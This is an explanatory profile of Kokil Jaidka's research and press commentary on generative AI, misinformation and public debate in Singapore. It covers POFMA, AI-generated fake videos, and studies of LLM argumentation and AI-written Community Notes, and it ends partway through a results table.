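# Kokil Jaidka on AI and public debate in Singapore

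## Kokil Jaidka's work and newspaper commentary on AI

Kokil Jaidka, an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), works in computational communication. Researchers in this field use software to study how people talk, argue and persuade, across far more text than any team could read. Jaidka applies these methods mainly to social media, studying how a platform's design affects political behaviour, public debate and users' wellbeing. Reporters have also asked for her views on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), particularly chatbots, AI-made pictures and whether the AI boom will last.

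### Career and research

Jaidka came to the subject from engineering. She has a bachelor's degree in information technology from Punjab Engineering College in India and a doctorate in information studies from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, according to NUS WING, a language-technology research group at the university. She says she spent three years as a senior computer scientist at Adobe Research before her academic career, and that her work there led to nine co-invented patents in digital marketing and language processing. From 2016 to 2018 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, where she worked with the computer scientist Lyle Ungar on the World Wellbeing Project, which estimates people's well-being from their language. She then held a fellowship at NTU before taking up her post at NUS.

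Jaidka divides the research into three lines. One is computational models of language, which score online writing for emotion, the quality of a discussion or the writer's wellbeing. In 2020, a study by Jaidka and colleagues in the United States and Australia found that the word "lol" distorts estimates of regional wellbeing based on Twitter posts. A program that takes "lol" as a sign of happiness will misjudge places where people use it for other reasons.

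Jaidka also does platform auditing, which means studying from outside how a platform's features and algorithms shape what people say and who gets heard. Jaidka's examples include hidden "like" counts and shadowbans, where a platform quietly limits the reach of a user's posts. Researchers use the term "affordance" for something a design lets users do or see, such as posting without a name. Jaidka's remaining line of research is field experiments on social media apps built for the purpose.

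The clearest reason for building whole apps comes from a talk that Jaidka gave in 2021 to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as one of eighteen new faculty members invited to speak. According to NUS Communications and New Media's *Budding young researcher in the field of AI* (2021), Jaidka argued that decisions made by AI would stay at the forefront of life on social media, and that auditing them requires a causal research design. Suppose that people on a platform with real names are politer than people on an anonymous one. The naming rule may have made them polite, or polite people may have preferred that platform, and observation alone can't cleanly separate the two. A researcher who controls the app can randomly assign people to use real names or stay anonymous, then compare the groups. The experiment is less realistic, though, because a few weeks on an unfamiliar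 app are not the same as years on Facebook.

Facebook funded some of this work. Jaidka was a co-investigator on a US$100,000 Facebook integrity award in 2019 for research into how affordances affect political discourse. Another grant, for 2025 to 2027, funds work on detecting hate speech across languages and cultures.

Jaidka's grant closest to AI and public debate is Digital Information Resilience, which Singapore's Ministry of Education is funding from 2023 to 2028. It supports the Information Gyroscope (iGYRO) programme at the university's Centre for Trusted Internet and Community. Jaidka lists her role as "Project PI" (principal investigator), while the centre names two other professors, Chen Tsuhan and Lee Mong Li, as the programme's leaders. Jaidka reports more than S$25 million in grants as principal investigator, including this one, so that total probably reflects the budgets of large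 teams.

iGYRO combines behavioural science, technology and policy research on misinformation, meaning false or misleading content whatever the intent of the person who shares it. NUS CTIC (2025) describes several tools from the programme. SNIFFER detects content taken out of context, such as a genuine photograph with a caption from some other event. Multilingual QACheck checks facts in several languages, RAMP is meant to disrupt the spread of harmful information, and DiversiNews puts a wider range of viewpoints in front of readers. That last one is a different kind of remedy from the others, because a reader can get a lopsided picture of an issue from articles that are all accurate. The centre credits these tools to the iGYRO team as a whole, and by September 2025 the team had published more than 30 papers.

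iGYRO (2025) lists Jaidka as moderator of the panel on countering misinformation at the programme's symposium on 28 April 2025. She also co-chairs the first publication ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for research on language software, according to ACL's *User:Kokilj*. The association set up the committee in February 2024. Her research also extends beyond computational work and AI. A 2025 paper with Insyirah Mujtahid and Nurul Huda Rashid, on visual resistance on Palestinian Instagram, won an award from the International Association for Media and Communication Research, according to NUS Communications and New Media's *Research @ CNM*.

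### Comments to the press

No signed newspaper piece by Jaidka on AI has been found. The media list that NUS CTIC kept from 2020 to July 2025 includes dozens of op-eds by her colleagues, but its only entries on Jaidka are news of her research and academic honours. Her newspaper commentary on AI therefore consists of remarks to reporters. These remarks need to be read with some care, because reporters choose which sentences to print, paraphrase the rest and supply most of the surrounding evidence.

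Jaidka's fullest remarks are in a feature by Teo Kai Xiang in The Straits Times of 3 January 2026. Teo looked back on 2025 as the year AI became unavoidable in Singapore, and asked whether the AI bubble would burst in 2026. Jaidka told Teo that productivity gains from AI are uneven, with "real, measurable improvements in some domains, and much thinner returns in others". The gains are clear where work is routine, modular and easy to evaluate. Teo's examples are certain programming tasks, writing for customer support and the calculations that predict new protein sequences. Jaidka said the gains "taper off quickly" once a task needs judgement, understanding of context or someone to take responsibility for the outcome. She added that in many studies experienced workers with AI produce work faster but not better, and sometimes worse, because they spend time checking and correcting output that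 sounds confident but is wrong.

Neither Jaidka nor Teo names those studies. Time spent on checking would explain why workers save fewer hours than they hoped, but not why the work gets worse. That would happen only if some errors got past the checkers or if checking took time away from something more useful. Jaidka may well have said this and the paraphrase left it out.

In this part of the feature, Teo cites a finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that 95 per cent of more than 300 corporate AI initiatives failed to turn a profit. This gives Jaidka's point only limited support, since a project can save staff a good deal of time and still lose money in its first year. The finding also doesn't sort tasks by how much judgement they need, which is what Jaidka's claim is about. Jaidka was describing the tools of 2025, and the point at which gains taper off will move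 as models improve.

The remarks on AI-generated images bear more directly on public debate. Jaidka sees a risk that the boundary between what is real and what is not will erode gradually, as the cues people once used to judge authenticity stop working. She does not expect a sudden moment when these images become indistinguishable from reality. Teo then states two implications without quoting or attributing them, so they may be Jaidka's or Teo's own. The first is that AI-generated misinformation can subtly reinforce what people already believe without deceiving anyone outright. The second is that individuals increasingly have to verify content themselves, because institutional safeguards lag behind the technology.

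Teo has decent evidence for the point about safeguards. In November 2025 the newspaper asked PropertyGuru, a property-listing platform, about AI-generated pictures of homes. The company replied that it did not allow fully AI-generated photos, and the pictures the newspaper had pointed out were removed. Six weeks later Teo searched the platform again and found multiple listings with undisclosed AI images, some of which replaced any real photograph of the home. So the platform enforced its rule when a journalist complained, but left everyone else to check the pictures themselves. This evidence comes from only one platform and concerns people looking for flats, not voters.

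There is much less evidence for the claim about beliefs. Teo's main examples are scams. In one, scammers use deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings or images that show people saying or doing what they did not) to impersonate others. The Singapore police and two other agencies warned the public about this in March 2025. In another, many accounts on the social network Threads used apparently AI-generated faces to draw people into conversation. Scammers need to fool their victims, so these examples don't show whether an image that fools nobody still hardens opinions. Researchers could test this by showing people political images that they know or suspect to be fake, and measuring whether their views shift compared with those of people who saw no images.

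Jaidka made no forecast about the bubble itself. She attributed much of the hype to output that looks competent even when it lacks grounding, precision or accountability. She said the gains are real if AI leads to sustained improvements in the quality of decisions, in learning or in what institutions can do. If it mainly produces more but less diverse content, and people spend more time verifying it, she described the result as "a reallocation of cognitive labour rather than a productivity revolution".

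This is a good question to put to an employer or a ministry, but it differs from the one in the headline. Whether a bubble bursts depends on what investors have paid compared with what companies eventually earn. The dot-com crash happened even though the internet turned out to be extremely useful. AI could easily pass Jaidka's test and still ruin many shareholders in AI companies. The test is also harder to apply than it sounds, because firms can count documents and hours fairly easily, but the quality of a decision may take years to show.

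Later that month a survey prompted a comment on chatbots. The Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, had surveyed 3,713 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and above in October and November 2025, and released the results on 20 January. Ngo (2026) reported them for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*. The survey found that 64 per cent of respondents used AI chatbots, and gave figures of 81.2 per cent for using them to search for information and 21.6 per cent for seeking advice on personal matters. The 81.2 per cent can't be a share of all respondents, because only 64 per cent use chatbots. The figures for each purpose are probably shares of users, in which case about 14 per cent of all respondents ask chatbots for personal advice, or roughly one in seven rather than the headline's one in five.

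Jaidka said of the findings that chatbots "give people false confidence even about knowledge, not just about relationships". She added that because chatbots offer interaction without obligation, they do not foster the shared experiences and mutual dependence that matter for social development. Ngo does not say where the quotation comes from, and it may have first appeared elsewhere.

The claim about false confidence is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it. About three quarters of respondents aged 21 to 35 said that they trust chatbots at least somewhat, against 53.1 per cent of those aged 51 and above. But respondents were also wary, with 87.3 per cent agreeing that chatbots can provide misleading information and 92.8 per cent saying that people should be more cautious with them. People who know that chatbots make mistakes can still fail to notice a particular one, which may be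 what Jaidka has in mind. To test this, researchers would have to compare how sure people are of an answer after a chat with whether the answer is right. The institute's questions about use, trust and worry don't measure accuracy.

The remark about obligation is more an argument about what friendship requires than a reading of the data. More than seven in ten respondents thought that chatbots can make it harder to form real social connections, but this is an opinion, and most of them must have been judging the effect on other people, since Ngo puts casual conversation with chatbots at only 11.8 per cent. The effect on any one person could also be good or bad, because someone who talks to a chatbot instead of a friend gives up contact that someone with no friend to call would not have had.

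On 4 May 2026, Jaidka gave the opening remarks at an iGYRO workshop on trust in AI chatbots and hosted its panel discussion. Ungar, her colleague from Pennsylvania, gave the keynote. According to NUS CTIC (2026), Ungar presented findings that empathy is a key driver of trust in chatbots, and that how human-like an agent appears can matter more than whether it is human. If that is right, a chatbot can earn trust through its manner, whatever the quality of its answers, which would be one source of the false confidence Jaidka described in January.

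The centre drew from the day the design principle that trust should be calibrated, so that it rises and falls appropriately, and that systems should recognise uncertainty and refuse tasks where trust would be misplaced. This is the centre's summary of a discussion among several people, so it can't count as Jaidka's own recommendation. In her printed remarks to the press, she doesn't ask anything of a government or a platform either. The recommendations under her name are in her academic writing, especially a 2025 policy article on generative AI and misinformation.

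## The policy case on generative AI and misinformation

Jaidka, Chen and colleagues published *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Generative AI* in the journal *Digital Government: Research and Practice* in February 2025. The article describes how false content changes when almost anyone can generate it, and what governments, platforms and the public might do in response. Its recommendations are the joint views of Jaidka and 12 co-authors, all at NUS. Eight of the 13 are computer scientists, and the rest include specialists in communication, law and public policy.

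Most of the article describes research that the iGYRO team had already published or planned to do, and it reports no new experiment. The authors often describe a measure without saying how strongly they favour it. The article is useful for learning what the team thinks needs doing, but it provides only weak evidence that any of the measures work.

### How generative AI changes false content

The authors start with how easy it has become to make fakes. Free software lets people with little technical skill produce videos of politicians doing things they never did, or write persuasive text for almost any position. As more people can make such content, it gets harder to work out who made a given piece.

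A fake can also be partly genuine. Someone can put a false headline above a real photograph, or replace a few key words of a real speech with synthetic audio, and the genuine part makes the rest more believable. The authors expect detection to lag behind generation, which makes sense because a detector usually needs examples of the forgeries it has to catch.

Generative AI also helps false content spread, because the people who make it can adapt it to particular platforms and audiences. In a randomised trial cited in the paper, chatbots that tailored their arguments to the other person were reportedly more persuasive than humans. Recommendation algorithms then determine what each user sees, and many people come across news through friends without looking for it.

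By that point the same claim may have reached someone several times. Economists call treating repeated information as if it were independent evidence "correlation neglect". A person who sees five posts about a failing bank may feel that five sources agree, even if all five copied one invented story. The paper cites laboratory research on this habit. Generative AI could make it worse, because rewording a story fifty ways now takes almost no effort and the posts no longer look like copies.

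The account of perception is less clear. The authors say that an "illusory truth effect" makes people more sceptical of the media, including reputable sources. But psychologists use that term for nearly the opposite: the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly. Both effects could occur, perhaps in different people, but they call for different remedies. Warnings may help people who believe too much but harm those who already doubt everything.

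Some evidence supports the psychologists' version. A sponsored article, Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025), describes an NTU study of 8,070 people in several countries. Participants were more likely to believe a deepfake if they had come across it before, and the effect was stronger among those who relied mainly on social media for news.

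### What the authors recommend

The recommendations are scattered through the article, and some are only options that the authors discuss with approval. The main ones are these:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rules | Governments and regulators | Base the law on broad principles and monitor new AI tools, so that rules don't go out of date before they take effect |
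| Friction and labels | Platforms | Slow down forwarding, prompt people to read before they share, and show where content came from |
| Media literacy | Schools, universities and the public | Teach people to question AI output and take responsibility for what they share |
| Checking tools | Researchers and developers | Warn users about doubtful content, much as antivirus software does, and eventually let AI systems correct falsehoods as they spread |
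| Shared standards | Governments in different countries | Agree on ethics, privacy and transparency while leaving room for local norms |

The authors are cautious about how far the law should reach. They point out that a hateful lie in a private diary isn't a crime, and that nobody punishes word-processing software for the threats people type on it. They think a falsehood does most of its harm through its effect on other people, which is a reason to regulate its spread before regulating the tools used to make it. They leave open whether the tools need rules of their own.

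Shared standards seem the hardest item to deliver. The authors describe how differently countries treat content that is harmful but legal, from the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts to China's broad censorship. Australia's government had already postponed its misinformation bill after objections over free speech, and dropped it in November 2024. Countries that disagree about which speech to allow could still agree on technical matters, such as how to record a file's origin, but probably not on much else.

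### POFMA and the 2024 election law

Singapore already had a law against online falsehoods when the paper was written. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) lets a minister act against a false statement of fact communicated in Singapore if the minister considers it in the public interest. The usual response is a correction order. The person responsible must add a correction notice to the original post (The Straits Times, 2023). The post stays up, so readers can see both versions. Ministers can also order a platform to display the notice, or order someone to take a statement down. Recipients must comply before they can ask the minister to reconsider. If that fails, they can appeal to the High Court.

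Critics object that this makes the government the first judge of statements about itself. The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) counted 89 cases since 2019, mostly against politicians, independent media and activists. The site is not a neutral source, since it has received POFMA orders itself, and the count doesn't show whether the statements were true. But the objection could apply even if ministers judged every case correctly, because a writer who fears an order may hold back a true claim that is hard to prove. A count of cases would not include claims withheld for this reason.

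Defenders of the law can reply that a correction adds information without removing any, and that a court can overturn it. I think this is a decent defence of correction orders.

It is a weaker defence of takedown orders, and an appeal that succeeds months later does little to help someone whose story was about an election.

Jaidka and colleagues mention the criticism without taking a side, add that other governments are considering similar laws, and propose to study POFMA alongside the rules in four other Asian cities. Eka Nugraha Putra, a research fellow at the Centre for Trusted Internet and Community, makes a related comparison in the centre's *The Information Gyroscope Symposium on Mis-, Dis-, and Mal-Information* (2025). Putra looked at penalties for false content in various countries, from fines to imprisonment, and concluded that their effectiveness in reducing its spread was questionable.

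The dispute over POFMA also shows the main problem with adaptive rules. Broad principles keep up with technology better than detailed rules do, but they give more discretion to whoever applies them, which POFMA's critics already object to. Independent review and published reasons for decisions would partly address this. The paper calls for balance and monitoring but doesn't say who would check the regulator.

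The 2024 election law is much narrower. It bans online election advertising that uses AI or other digital editing to show candidates saying or doing something they did not, if the result is realistic enough for people to believe. The ban runs from the issue of the writ of election until the polls close, which was 15 April to 3 May in 2025. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, but not obvious jokes or fakes of people who aren't candidates.

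The authors last consulted their online sources in August 2024, before Parliament passed this law, and they don't propose amendments to either act. They mostly propose non-legislative measures, such as teaching, labels and checking tools, which can be used all year and can deal with misleading text or a genuine photograph with a false caption.

### What voters noticed in 2025

The 2025 general election was the first under the new law. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,071 eligible voters, conducted for the Institute of Policy Studies between 5 and 20 May, just after polling day. Of these voters, 64.3 per cent said they had rarely or never encountered AI-manipulated content during the election, and 35.8 per cent said they had sometimes or more often.

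Soon and colleagues acknowledge at least three explanations. There may have been little such content, the new law may have deterred people from making it, or voters may have failed to recognise it. The survey can't distinguish between these. The broadcaster CNA did find 73 AI-generated or manipulated election videos on TikTok between 15 and 19 April. But they showed politicians in football kit and imperial court robes, which few people would mistake for real events, so the law probably didn't cover many of them.

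About half of respondents (53.4 per cent) were confident that they could identify AI-manipulated content, but they may be overconfident. Lingua Sinica's *Unsuspecting Singapore* describes a Cyber Security Agency survey in which only a quarter of Singaporeans could tell deepfakes from authentic videos. Soon and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence substantially exceeded their accuracy on 13 of 16 test videos.

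The results on trust give the article mixed support. Most respondents (64.3 per cent) agreed that deepfakes make it hard to trust what is true online, which fits the article's concern about scepticism. But trust in the media as a source of election information rose between 2020 and 2025, and the digital versions of established Singapore outlets were the most trusted. People seem to have become wary of the internet in general but, at least so far, still trust reputable sources.

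Respondents also had more confidence in the government (70.2 per cent) than in technology companies (57.9 per cent) to deal with the risks of AI in elections. The survey may overstate the public's confidence in the government. Only 15.8 per cent of the sample reported voting for the opposition, which won about a third of the valid votes, so opposition voters were either underrepresented or reluctant to say how they voted.

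Teaching people about AI fakes can backfire, even though low recognition looks like a good argument for media literacy. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation (false content spread to deceive) or art. The viewers became more likely to dismiss both genuine and fake online news as false, but no better at telling them apart.

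The best reply is that lessons should teach people how to check a claim, not just show them what AI can do. An experiment from Jaidka's project gives some reason to think people would use the skill. According to the symposium programme, Wencong Li asked 2,200 people in the US how much money they would accept to share various headlines. Both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to share true headlines that went against their politics than false ones that suited them. If people mostly prefer to share the truth, helping them find it should reduce the spread of falsehoods, though Li's participants were American and knew they were in a study.

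Another of Jaidka's studies raises a more basic doubt about concentrating on AI. She and her colleagues built an app that hid political content and political elites' accounts from people's Twitter timelines for a month. Users became less susceptible to misinformation and less hostile to the other side. The Centre for Trusted Internet and Community abstract suggests that the routine amplification of politicians may be a more fundamental cause of these problems than what platforms usually try to fix. If so, AI fakes would be a smaller part of the problem than the 2025 article implies, although the two explanations are compatible.

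### The fake videos of 2026

After the quiet election, CNA analysed nearly 300 AI-generated Chinese-language videos from more than 30 YouTube channels and found that seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, often with invented stories of political infighting. The videos had millions of views, though experts told CNA that bots might account for some of those views, according to the South China Morning Post. Malay Mail (2026) reported that YouTube told CNA it had terminated the channels CNA flagged.

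The election law didn't apply because there was no election. POFMA did apply, but ministers chose not to use it. In a written answer to Parliament on 5 March, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) said that Singapore residents would recognise the storylines as entirely made up, and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos. It called an informed and vigilant public the "first line of defence", and conceded that similar videos had resurfaced.

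This is more defensible than it may sound, because people can fail to spot a synthetic face and still know that the prime minister isn't about to resign. But the argument only works for stories that are easy to recognise as false. The government took a harder line in a case involving race. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, reported in July that the government had blocked 14 posts, mainly in Chinese, suggesting that Indians were overrunning Singapore.

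Language also complicates any correction. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies at NTU, warned that an official denial in English may never reach someone who watched a sensational video in Mandarin, or may look to them like suppression of the truth. In the Wong case, the government's statement did appear in Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper. The iGYRO team's multilingual fact-checker could also help, if viewers choose to use it.

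CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (July 2026) described AI-made videos in which Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, appears to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods about it. The videos had more than a million views in total, an average of roughly 4,000 each. The NUS School of Computing, in a notice with the same title, puts the number of videos at over 300.

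Anthony Tung, who co-wrote the 2025 article, told CNA that viewers keep watching content they half-suspect is synthetic, because "detection does not equal rejection". This is a serious problem for checking tools, since a warning that a video is fake achieves little if the viewer had already guessed and didn't mind. The team proposes explaining what is wrong as well as flagging it, as SNIFFER does for pictures with misleading captions. That might work on someone who suspects the face is fake but believes the figures, and it would be worth testing on the Jack Ma videos. AI systems that make corrections on their own could also introduce biases, which the team would counter by giving users tools to reason through the evidence themselves.

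Tung's comments also point to a problem with labels. In NUS School of Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he*, he says that people can now run these tools on an ordinary desktop, where platforms' safeguards don't apply. Someone who wants to deceive can pick a tool that adds no watermark. The 2025 article acknowledges that synthetic text is almost impossible to label consistently, and people may need the most help with text. When Shaojing Fan, another iGYRO researcher, tested how people respond to a collection of 154,552 media posts, participants were less sensitive to AI-generated posts that contained only text than to those with both text and pictures.

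One way round this is to label human-made content instead, which the paper describes as increasingly feasible. News organisations could certify their photographs, so that a missing label would be a reason for caution. This would disadvantage ordinary people who have genuine footage but no way to certify it.

Friction has a different weakness. WhatsApp limited message forwarding in India in 2018, after rumours on the service led to several lynchings. The paper compares such limits to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. It also cites a study using data from India, Brazil and Indonesia, which found that the limits delay false content but don't stop disinformation campaigns in public groups. The 2026 campaigns suggest a further gap, since someone who can generate 300 separate videos doesn't need anyone to forward them. A delay is still valuable when a rumour could get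 someone killed within hours, but it matters much less for a channel that uploads every day.

Tung says that his group is "not trying to stop the flood anymore" and is instead building a "safety jacket" for users. This fits the article's emphasis on resilience but partly abandons its goal of intervening when people create false content.

The scale of AI-generated misinformation is hard to measure. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos making false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views. In October, CNA's *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026) found close to 400 posts with nearly 12 million views, an average of about 30,000 each. Some of the posts came from accounts that appeared to be working together, so coordination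 may affect reach as much as the quality of the fakes does. None of these figures measures how many viewers lived in Singapore or believed what they saw.

### Fakes that pay

Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University, offers a simpler explanation for why the videos keep coming back. In *Fakes are good business, don’t expect AI to stop generating them* (The Straits Times, 2026), she argues that sensational falsehoods attract attention and attention brings in advertising revenue, so platforms have a financial reason not to remove them too eagerly. Fakes are also cheap to make, while detection systems are expensive and can expose a company to lawsuits if they flag a true story. Lim wants companies to design their products more responsibly and consumers to be more discerning, but she considers it unfair to leave the checking to consumers. She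 says new policies may have to disrupt the business model.

Lim's main example is Grok, the AI system on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days. After a backlash, X moved the image tools behind a paywall, which critics said turned abuse into a premium product. The example shows a company earning money from a harmful tool, but the images weren't misinformation in the usual sense.

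Later evidence fits her argument better. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that use AI presenters and narration to imitate news reports cheaply, sometimes adding invented events. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) describes a similar business in which human actors pose as independent commentators, reading scripts for cheap political videos made to earn advertising money. YouTube terminated 20 channels after Semafor's report. Because the actors are real people, a law or detector aimed only at deepfakes would miss them.

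Profit is not the only motive for misinformation. Whoever made the videos about Wong may have had a political aim, and a state that wants to weaken confidence in Singapore's government would keep paying for them after the advertising money stopped. YouTube's removals show that platforms act against spam, though often only after a journalist has found it. But where money is the motive, cutting off a channel's advertising income would remove the reason to make the next video, which neither correction notices nor better-informed viewers can do. Jaidka and colleagues plan to study the financial and reputational rewards that individuals get from sharing information, but their recommendations don't address the platforms' advertising revenue.

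## Three studies of online argument, correction and anonymity

Three studies that Jaidka co-wrote test ideas that the 2025 policy article relies on. They examine how persuasively large language models (LLMs) argue, whether LLMs can correct false posts, and whether anonymity makes political discussion worse. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. None of the studies is about Singapore, and much of the material comes from American politics.

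### How well LLMs argue back

In *“Reasoning” with Rhetoric*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2025) studied counter-arguments, or replies that try to change someone's mind. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They suspected a trade-off in which a reply packed with evidence may read like an essay, while a livelier one may have very little substance. The published version covers 38,000 arguments. Their earlier preprint, *Auditing Counterfire* (2024), covers 32,000 and describes the method in detail.

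For the preprint, the team took 2,000 political posts, each with evidence that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia and four news organisations. They gave these to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Koala-13B and PaLM 2, and to versions of the first two that they had trained further on ChangeMyView arguments. Each model answered each post in three styles. The plain prompt called for a convincing reply that used the evidence. The "reciprocity" prompt called for questions that draw out the reader's views, and the "justification" prompt called for facts, common ground and references. Candela, an older argument-writing program, supplied another 2,000 replies for comparison.

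In one post, a user argued that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should have to sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. The search system retrieved evidence that about 1 per cent of American parents get exemptions, and that unvaccinated children may put themselves and others at risk of diseases such as whooping cough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain reply was that the cause of a death isn't always clear and that some parents can't get or afford vaccines. Its reciprocity reply included questions about whether blaming parents was the best approach and what would happen if a child had a rare reaction to the vaccine. Its justification reply called the idea "misguided and unfair" and appealed to personal freedom.

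None of the passages printed in the preprint uses the evidence. That isn't very surprising, because the evidence mostly supports the person the model was supposed to argue against. The models could use only what the search returned, whereas a human debater could have looked for something better, and the researchers assumed that the search worked perfectly. The justification reply is the oddest of the three, since the model was told to include facts and common ground and included neither.

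The team measured the use of evidence across all the posts by comparing each reply with the evidence supplied. Only about a third of the words matched, but a score for similarity of meaning averaged 0.725, which they took as a sign of good paraphrasing. This is a weak test, because two passages about vaccination will score as similar even if their conclusions differ.

They assessed style with crowdworkers and an automatic classifier. The classifier scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies at 0.49 for reciprocity when the prompt asked for it and 0.09 under the plain prompt. For justification, the scores were 0.24 when the prompt asked for more evidence and 0.26 under the plain prompt, so asking apparently made no difference.

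Crowdworkers rated a sample of replies on grammar, relevance, richness of content, logic and overall effectiveness, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on all five. In about a tenth of cases, PaLM 2 argued for the opinion it was meant to oppose. An automatic scorer of argument quality rated Koala-13B's plain replies (0.89) well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's (0.74). The crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a good reason not to rely on automatic scores alone.

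In the most important test for public debate, 1,879 crowdworkers in the US each saw at least one post with a human reply and three versions by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ranked the replies by persuasiveness, with lower ranks being better. Human replies averaged 2.19 in the justification style, compared with 2.56 for the model's, and 2.24 in the reciprocity style, compared with 2.93. The human replies tended to make fewer claims, give more specific detail and be less polite.

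In the preprint, Verma and colleagues also conclude that people preferred reciprocal replies to evidence-based ones. But in their reported averages, evidence-based replies ranked better, at 2.56 compared with 2.93 (lower is better). Either the figures or the conclusion must be wrong, so the finding of a trade-off between style and evidence is less certain than the finding of a gap between the model and people.

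The human replies came from a collection of winning arguments, so the model was probably being compared with better-than-average writers. People can also call an argument persuasive without changing their minds.

More importantly, newer models may have closed the gap. The published version adds GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and LLaMA-3.1, and still reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo fell short of people in rhetoric and persuasion. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) found that LLM replies on ChangeMyView resemble textbook arguments, respectful and positive in tone, and differ enough from human ones for a simple classifier to spot them. This fits the earlier finding about politeness. The trouble with evidence looks easier to fix. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote more persuasive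 and more factual replies when they could draw on live information from the web. Together with the trial cited in the policy article, in which chatbots that tailored their arguments beat humans, this suggests that the 2025 result won't hold for long, if it still holds.

The study gives some support to Jaidka's remark to The Straits Times about AI output that looks competent but lacks grounding. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were fluent and relevant but often made little use of the facts provided. The study also shows that a model will argue against almost any position on request, a concern raised in the policy article. It can't support the claim that AI-generated misinformation hardens existing beliefs, because nobody measured the readers' beliefs before and after.

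It is also unclear whether the rankings would hold in Singapore. The posts were in English, the raters lived in the US, and people post on ChangeMyView because they want to hear the other side. Someone who never asked for an argument might react worse to a blunt reply. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by asking Singapore residents to rank replies about housing or immigration in each of the country's main languages.

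### Correcting false posts

Corrections of falsehoods should be easier to judge than arguments about opinions, because they can be checked against facts. In *On the Limitations of LLM-Synthesized Social Media Misinformation Moderation*, a 2025 workshop paper co-authored by Jaidka, Singh, Wu and colleagues tested LLMs on a task taken from Community Notes, an X feature that lets volunteers propose short notes giving context to misleading posts. The public sees a note only if enough contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful.

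The researchers collected misleading tweets and their human-written notes into a test called ModBench, and asked a range of open and closed LLMs to write their own notes. The researchers gave the models examples of human notes and the web sources the human writers had used. The models' notes still had "persistent and significant flaws" when held to the human standard for accuracy, coherence and reliable citation. Since the models already had relevant sources, a failure to find them can't be the main explanation. The researchers concluded that reliable correction still needed trustworthy information written by people.

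Within a year, Jaidka and some of the same colleagues had much better results with *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), which splits the job into three steps. An LLM first lists what is missing or disputed in a post and writes a search query for each one. A model with web access then searches for those points and writes a short fact-checking article. Finally, a model without web access condenses the article into a note, which may cite only links from the article.

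One tweet claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material. The tweet didn't name the legislation, and five volunteers' notes on the tweet conflicted. GitSearch listed the unnamed law as a gap, then searched and identified it as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material. A general search about the legality of abuse images could have produced a note that was true but didn't address the tweet's claim.

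Two evaluators compared notes on 100 tweets about US politics, some written by GitSearch using Gemini-2.5-Flash and others by humans and rated helpful by Community Notes. They preferred GitSearch's note in 69 per cent of comparisons. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, GitSearch's notes averaged 3.87 and the human notes 3.36. The two were similar in factual accuracy, and the main difference was that GitSearch's notes more often included all the necessary context.

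The same model with ordinary web search scored 3.44, slightly above the human notes, so not all of the improvement since ModBench comes from GitSearch's method. Better models may account for much of it, though the two studies used different tweets and judges. GitSearch beat ordinary search in 59 per cent of comparisons, but with only 100 tweets that could plausibly be luck.

The comparison with people also makes the AI look better than it would in real use. Volunteers wrote their notes while the story was developing, whereas GitSearch searched later, when more evidence was online. When Singh and colleagues had another LLM score the notes by month, notes on tweets from May 2025 scored higher than those from the following three months, which fits this explanation. GitSearch also did poorly on vague posts, such as one that read only "FIRED." The two researchers, who know American politics, are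 not representative of the politically mixed crowd that decides which notes appear on X. The team recommends using the system with human oversight.

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *COMMUNITYFACT*, another paper with Jaidka as a co-author, tested the more basic skill of telling true claims from false ones. They used GPT-5.5 to turn posts and helpful notes from 2025 into 15,992 self-contained claims about politics and finance, in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. They held back the most recent 3,578 for testing ten models. Seven of these were open models from the Aya, Ministral, EuroLLM and Qwen3 families, and the best of them scored 69.9 out of 100. The other three could also search the web:

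| Model | Answering directly | With extra reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

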